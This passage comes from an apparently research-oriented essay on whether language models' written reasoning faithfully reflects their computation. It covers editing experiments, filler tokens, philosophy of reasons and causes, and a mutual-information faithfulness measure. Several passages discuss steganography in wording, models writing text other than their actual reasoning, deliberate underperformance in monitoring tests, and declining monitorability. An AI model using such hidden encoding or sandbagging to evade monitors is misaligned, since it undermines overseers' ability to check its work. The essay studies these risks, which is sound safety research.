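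Returning to the usual choice and identifying the altered text as foreign were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. With altered reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases and identified the text as foreign in about 35%. In a quarter of all cases, it returned to its usual choice but still attributed the altered text to itself. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual choice.

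G. and Lindsey (2026) give direct evidence of two mechanisms in *From Simulation to Enaction*. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they found hidden-state directions that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the hidden state along these directions towards high surprise made the model's next-token probabilities more spread out, so the directions help produce the model's reaction to surprise.

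They then tested the model's explicit reports. They asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone else had written the opening. The model usually said, correctly, that someone had. But when they replaced the stored keys and values of the user's request with those of a request to describe haggis, it no longer reported any interference. This happened even when they made the replacement after the model had finished its answer, just before the report. The effect on the report came entirely from the part of the change outside the surprise directions. The model apparently worked out its report at the end by comparing the answer with the request, without using the signal that drives its reaction.

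Reporting tampering is also harder than reacting to it. A model can react if it has some sign that a number doesn't fit, but to report tampering it has to conclude that someone else put the number there, and models make many mistakes of their own. In the addition study, models usually responded with something like "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212", as if the error were an ordinary mistake. When a model commented on the odd word in Cetoli's test, it typically called the word a typo or a joke, or blamed the user's question.

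A model's failure to report an edit is therefore poor evidence that the edit left its processing undisturbed.

### Whether the reaction can be modelled

Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm by experiment how a model behaves in ordinary runs. Interventions may move the model out of the ordinary causal structure that people want to know about and into a different one.

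The best reply is that the model's reaction to the edit is part of how the model works. The edit doesn't change the weights, so the same function produces both the ordinary behaviour and the reaction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that any causal account of a computation depends on how someone divides it into variables and which interventions they allow. On this view, Kang's results show that "the next number depends on the second 511" was too simple a description, not that causal structure is unstable. A better description would include whether the copies agree.

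Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the results implied by the first and second copies of 511, and $q$ the result implied by the question. A rough rule would be

$$Y = \begin{cases} x_2 & \text{if } x_1 = x_2 \\ q \text{ (usually)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule gives 541 in an ordinary run, 641 when both copies change, and usually 541 when only one changes. It can therefore explain all three results without a change in mechanism.

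A simple majority vote among the two copies and the question would do so too, without any reaction. The frozen-attention experiment helps separate these explanations. If the model always gave its three sources the same weight, attention patterns from edited and unedited runs should have had similar effects. The difference between 73.3% and 14.7% suggests that the weights shift after an edit.

Other studies suggest that such reactions follow regular patterns. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models judge whether a worked addition is valid. They found attention heads, mostly in the lower and middle layers, that check whether two numbers match. If a text gave 5 + 8 as 16 and then concluded that Jane had 13 apples, the models could usually detect the error. If it gave 16 both times, they mostly judged it valid, although they could all do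 the addition. Replacing the activity of just six of these heads made a 1.5-billion-parameter model detect many of the errors it had missed.

These heads respond to a disagreement between copies, as gpt-oss-20b seems to, and both kinds of model miss an error that the text repeats consistently. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the check taking place in the middle layers, before the model has fully worked out the correct sum in the higher ones. The correct sum can be present even when the model gets the answer wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) recovered both the model's answer and the correct one from its hidden states on three-digit additions.

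G. and Lindsey even give a formula for part of the reaction. They added single tokens to a fixed text and measured the entropy $H$ of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. With $S$ for the surprise of the added token, the change in entropy was roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

So entropy rises in proportion to how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope $a$ was similar for chat text and web pages. The constant $\beta$ was strongly negative for chat text, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

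Models' visible reactions to edits are also fairly regular. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models. About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning express doubt. That share jumped right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning instead cut the share to about 8% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Even an edit that preserves the meaning can therefore change how the model continues.

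The reply is convincing about what happens after an edit, but less so about what happens in an ordinary run, where both copies and the question all imply 541. The rule above, the majority vote and many other rules give the same answer in that case, so an account of how the model reacts to edits could fit every edited run and still be wrong about which source the model normally uses.

### What would decide the matter

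If researchers understood the reaction well, they should be able to suppress or subtract it in several ways and get the same estimate of how much the model ordinarily depends on a step. So far, the estimates for the second addition are 56.6% with the doubt direction removed, 73.3% with attention frozen and 100% with both copies changed. The last figure is for two numbers instead of one, so it needn't match the others exactly. But if the estimates remained this far apart after more careful work, that would support Kang's pessimism.

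Freezing attention may put the model in an unnatural state, as other patches can, so it needs its own checks. Researchers could impose attention patterns from other unedited sums on unedited text and see whether the model still adds correctly. If accuracy fell sharply, the 73.3% would be hard to trust. The existing control shows that borrowing weights from another sum doesn't raise the rate. But some of the 73.3% could still come from imposing weights from unedited runs on edited text, because those weights, unlike weights from edited runs, don't suit it. To explain why both kinds of freezing lowered the rate at the copying step, Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing generally damages mechanisms. A narrower test would freeze only the attention weights that link the position of the new sum to the two copies of 511.

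Another approach is to make edits that the model reacts to less. Researchers could vary how surprising the new number is, measure the effect at each level of surprise, and estimate the effect at the level found in unedited text. On-policy replacements, like those in *Thought Branches*, come close to this because they use text the model might have written anyway.

This should work reasonably well for plans and opinions, where a model often has several likely ways to continue. It will be much harder for a step like the second 511, because the model has just written that number and is almost certain to repeat it, which makes any other number very unlikely.

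## Whether the text acts through what it says

Even if a test that the model doesn't react to shows that the written steps for 17 × 24 helped produce the answer 408, they may have helped for reasons other than the arithmetic in them. For example, a longer text gives the network more positions at which to compute, and unrelated text of the same length would do that too. Reading the steps to find out why the model answered 408 would then be misleading, even though they were among the causes.

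Philosophers have studied a similar gap in people, between what caused a belief or action and the reason for it.

### Reasons and causes

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A driver might know that children cross near a school, which is a good reason to slow down, but slow down only because of a police car. Davidson held that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought only causation could distinguish that reason from the others a person has.

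But a reason can cause someone to do something without their doing it for that reason. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that letting go would rid him of both, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. *On deviant causal chains* notes that his belief and desire both cause the loosening and make sense of it, as Davidson's simple theory requires. Yet he didn't let go intentionally, because his grip loosened from nerves and not because he decided to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

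Reasoning text can have the same problem, whether or not models have beliefs and desires. The line "17 × 4 = 68" supports the answer 408, because the answer follows from that line and the one before it. The line may also be a cause of the answer, but it could be a cause without the model ever using the 68.

### Basing a belief on a reason

Epistemologists ask what makes a belief based on a particular piece of evidence. Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* describes someone who has good evidence for her belief but doesn't base the belief on it. Sam sees a reliable forecast that gives a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts. She believes it will rain only because she woke up feeling sure of it.

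One belief can help cause another without being the evidence for it, so causation alone doesn't explain what it is to base a belief on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga that is similar to the climber. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea on their leg and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Their belief that they saw Sylvia helped cause the belief about their leg, but it isn't their evidence for it.

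The entry describes several attempts to repair the causal theory. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as reasons. This rules out Sylvia's case, because the pain comes in between, but it also rules out the early steps of any long argument. On this theory, the answer 408 would rest on the line "340 + 68 = 408" but not on the 340 two lines earlier, although it would still depend on that 340. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it. That would be hard to test in a language model without first settling whether models have beliefs.

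John Turri's proposal is easier to apply. He requires that the way the reason causes the belief display one of the person's habits of thought, such as concluding q from "p" and "if p then q". A series of edits can show whether a model has such a habit, which a single run can't. If the model has a habit of adding the numbers on the page, it should answer 418 when the 68 is changed to 78, and 428 when it is changed to 88.

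In 1971 Keith Lehrer challenged the causal theory with the opposite kind of case, in which a reason seems to support a belief without causing it. A lawyer's client has almost certainly committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves this. He sees that the argument is sound, but the murders are so horrible that he badly wants the killer of all eight to have been found. The argument alone could not overcome that wish, so only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer held that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

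Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief comes solely from the cards, it isn't knowledge and isn't even justified. Marshall Swain kept the causal theory but widened it, so that a reason also counts if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been missing. Bondy and Carter side with Lehrer on the main point. They argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence and that drawing an inference is enough for basing, but they don't claim that he knows his client is innocent.

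A model that settles on an answer and then writes a sound argument for it is in roughly the lawyer's position. Goldman's verdict seems more useful for people who read reasoning text to predict what a model will do. If someone found a flaw in his argument, the lawyer would still believe in his client's innocence because of the cards, so the argument is a poor guide to what would change his mind.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists two more theories, which resemble common tests of language models. According to one, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. This resembles the test of deleting the text to see whether the answer changes, and overdetermination is a problem for both. According to the other theory, what a belief rests on depends on which reasons the person would give if asked to defend it.

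People can be wrong about their own reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. The main criticism, from Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978, is that many of these experiments asked people about something they could not observe. Each shopper saw only one arrangement, and the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers. A shopper who said "the knit is better" may also have been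 partly right, if position made that pair's knit look better and this led to the choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 is harder to defend in this way, because researchers found no sign in the network of the steps it described.

### Three other ways for text to help

If reasoning text improves a model's answers, the most obvious explanation is that the model uses what the text says, but at least three others would also make the text a cause.

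The text may help by adding positions. Each token gives the model another column of hidden states, which it could use to work on the question whatever the token is.

The wording may also contain information that a reader would miss. For example, a model could write "times" when the answer is even and "×" when it is odd, and then use this signal later, though both would mean the same to a person. Researchers call this steganography. It could develop without the model intending it, because training could reward any habit of wording that helps.

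Finally, the style may prompt better answers. In the text that models learn from, careful working probably comes before right answers more often than a hasty guess does. A model that predicts what comes next could therefore answer better after text that looks careful, even if the working is irrelevant. Of the three, this case is closest to the climber, because the content of the text supports the answer but the text has its effect through its style.

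The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that is true. In the last column, the researcher also deletes everything after the edited number.

| Why the text helps | Replace it with dots | Reword it | Change 68 to 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds positions | Still helps | Still helps | Answer stays 408 |
| The wording carries hidden information | No longer helps | No longer helps | Answer stays 408 |
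| The style is careful | No longer helps | Still helps if the new style is equally careful | Answer stays 408 |
| The model uses the arithmetic | No longer helps | Still helps | Answer becomes 418 |

Only the last column isolates the arithmetic. The number of positions, the wording and the style are almost the same with 78 as with 68, so they give the model no reason to answer 418 in particular. This is another advantage of counting only flips to target. An answer of 408 doesn't rule out an effect of the arithmetic, because the model may have reacted to the edit.

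The filler test replaces the text with dots, which keeps the positions and removes everything else. The paraphrase test changes the words but keeps the meaning. In Anthropic's 2023 tests, dots didn't help the model and rewording did almost no harm. This is evidence against the explanations that the text helped that model by adding positions or by carrying information hidden in its wording. Neither result is conclusive. A model may be able to compute at positions that hold its own words but not at positions that hold a row of dots, which it has rarely seen before an answer. Rewording also usually preserves the order of the steps and the choice of what to mention, and either could carry a signal.

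When rewording lowers accuracy, the loss of hidden information is only one possible cause. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, the paraphrases that lowered accuracy also removed about half of the expressions of doubt. The models may have done worse because the new text sounded more confident and prompted less checking. Researchers could test this by rewording the text while keeping its expressions of doubt.

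### Dots that do help

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, gave the clearest early evidence that extra positions can help by themselves. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, on an artificial problem called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 9. A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples, and the model can check each one independently. With a row of dots before the answer, the network could spread this work over many columns and collect the results at the end.

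On longer lists, the model did much better with dots than when it had to answer immediately. To test whether the dots' hidden states were useful, the researchers froze most of the trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available, as expected if the work was spread across them.

However, the model learned to use dots only when its training also included examples with the working written out, in a form that split the problem into independent parts. Examples where each written step depended on the one before didn't work. The 2024 result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to use dots, but commercial models of the time showed little sign of doing so.

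Newer models benefit from filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had models answer competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from that year, got 45% right, and 51% when Greenblatt put filler, such as a count from 1 upward, before the answer. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

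The counting result is good evidence that extra positions help, because the numbers carry no information about the problem. The repetition result is a little less clear. The causal mask prevents the network from using the end of a problem when it processes the start. In a second copy, it can process the start using the whole problem, which may help even if the number of positions doesn't matter.

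Filler results also give only a lower limit on how much the extra positions contribute. Suppose a model gets 45% right with no text, 51% with filler and 90% with its own reasoning. The extra positions then contribute at least 6 of the 45 points that the reasoning adds. They might contribute more if the model computes better at the positions of its own words than at filler positions. But this comparison can't show whether it does, and most of the gain could equally come from the content.

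### When a model has to write

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing what a model can do with and without written reasoning. If it can't solve a problem when it has to answer immediately, but can after reasoning in text, some writing was necessary for its success. This comparison avoids the problems of editing, because the text stays as the model wrote it.

The conclusion is limited, though, because the model might have needed some text but not this text (17 × 25 − 17 also gives 408), or only the token positions the text occupied. It may also have failed without text because of how the researchers asked. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends measuring this ability only after substantial fine-tuning on similar tasks, because a model with little practice at answering immediately may look less able than it is. For tests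 of monitoring, it adds that some training helps guard against models that underperform on purpose.

Showing that a model needs its text is most informative when a problem takes many steps in sequence. As Korbak and colleagues argue, a long enough chain of calculations has to pass through written tokens. Filler dots can't carry that chain, because a dot is the same token whatever the late layers have computed. Dots can let the model do more calculations in parallel, as in 3SUM, but not a longer chain.

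If a problem needs a longer chain of sequential steps than the network's layers allow, the model's choice of tokens must carry intermediate results. Extra token positions and a generally careful style then can't be the whole explanation. The model could still encode those results in its wording rather than in what the text says, and a paraphrase test could help rule that out. It is difficult to show that a problem needs such a long chain, because the model may have memorised part of the answer or found a shortcut.

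As models improve, they can do more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines how this ability changes with a model's design and training. One of the factors is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes from the average surprisal over N tokens:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

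A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after initial training reason better without text, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this ability.

OpenAI also studied controllability, how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase it. A model with more control over its text could more easily write something other than the reasoning it uses. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

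*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that a model's perplexity correlates strongly with its ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Looping would let a model do a longer chain of calculations before it writes each token, which would weaken the argument that it has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems.

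The correlation isn't surprising by itself, because models with lower perplexity tend to be better at most things. Suppose one model solves 40% of a set of problems without writing any text and 60% with it, and its successor solves 60% and 90%. The successor can do more without writing, but the share of problems it solves only by writing has also grown, from 20% to 30%. Redwood Research therefore proposes comparing gains in what models can do without writing with gains in their overall ability. If a new architecture improves ability without writing by an unusual amount for a given gain in overall ability, the model probably needs its text less. Redwood also wants companies to report opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of calculations that a model can do without writing anything a person could read.

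Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds evidence from outside the developers. In December, it reported that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This finding is broader than OpenAI's because the monitors the institute describes read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

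When a model can't solve a problem without writing, a monitor can be sure that the model used its text for some of the work. This no longer follows if the model can solve the problem either way. It may still have used the text, but only a test of the text itself can establish whether it did.

### Comparing logical support with dependence

Most tests check whether the final answer depended on the text. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) check every step for such dependence. They compare the earlier steps that a step logically needs with those that the model's predictions depend on. The comparison combines two ideas from the debate about basing, that a reason must support a belief and that the reason must make a difference to the belief.

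They first have a capable language model read the reasoning and pick, for each step, a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, implies that step. They call this set the step's semantic support. In the 17 × 24 transcript, "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" need only the question, "340 + 68 = 408" needs both of those lines, and the final answer needs only the line before it.

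Then they measure how much information about a step comes from its support and how much more comes from the rest of the earlier text. Let $q$ be the question, $A_i$ a step, $\sigma_i$ its support and $R_i$ all the other earlier steps, with the final answer counted as the last step. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$D_1 = \sum_i I(A_i;\, R_i \mid q, \sigma_i), \qquad D_2 = \sum_i I(A_i;\, \sigma_i \mid q)$$

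$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

The version of the unfaithfulness measure for a single response is based on how far the model's next-token probabilities shift depending on whether it has all the earlier text, only the support, or only the question. If the last line of the transcript supplied 1.9 bits of information about the final answer and the two lines before it another 0.1, the answer's unfaithfulness would be 5%.

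To check the measure, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model private information and told it not to mention that information in its reasoning. In one condition, the information was that an expert agreed with the model's original answer, which they expected to raise the score for the answer. In another, it was an outline of subgoals taken from the model's original reasoning, which they expected to raise the score for the whole text.

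| Question set | Answer: no hint | Answer: expert agrees | Whole text: no hint | Whole text: outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 3.1% | 5.0% | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | 2.9% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linking several facts) | 5.5% | 7.7% | 26.0% | 32.8% |

All six scores moved in the expected direction, although the outline had only a small effect on the two mathematics sets. The expert's agreement did not raise the score for the whole text. So the measure gives some indication of where in the text the hidden influence acted. But the score is a ratio, so it can rise because the model relied more on unsupported text or because it relied less on the support. When a hint already supplies the answer, the model relies less on its last line, which could raise the score even if the model relies no more on the rest of the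 text.

In every model and question set, answers with higher scores tended to be ones the model was less certain of, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The scores had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right. Part of the correlation with uncertainty may result from how the score is calculated, because when the last line makes the model almost certain of the answer, the rest of the text can change its prediction only slightly.

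Liu and colleagues also looked at steps that no chain of support connects to the answer. In the Qwen model, these steps accounted for 31% to 55% of all the dependence measured. When the researchers deleted them and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. The logical structure of the text was therefore a fairly good guide to which steps the model could do without.

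Training a model to rely on the supporting steps had only a slight effect. On MATH, a smaller Qwen model's unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. It was 19.7% when the training favoured supported steps, and 18.3% when steps that lead nowhere were also removed from the training text, still above the original 17.3%.

The measure assumes that each step has one correct set of supporting steps and that a language model can find it. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when different models identify these sets. But a step can follow from more than one set. If the text calculates 408 twice, by different methods, the answer follows from either result. The procedure picks one and counts any use of the other as unfaithful.

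It also counts every influence on a step's wording as dependence. If the first two lines use "×" and end without a full stop, the model will give a higher probability to a third line in the same style, even if its content doesn't follow from theirs. This effect is harmless, but it adds to $D_1$ and may account for some of the 18% to 26% in the table for unhinted text. Leaving steps out also creates gaps in the text, which may be part of the reason the model's predictions shift.

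Every term in the measure is conditioned on the question, so the measure divides up the influence of the earlier steps and leaves out the question's direct influence. If a model could work out 408 from "17 × 24" without its written steps, neither the last line nor the lines before it would add much information about the answer, so both parts of the answer's score would be close to zero. Their ratio would then be weak evidence of whether the model used its text.
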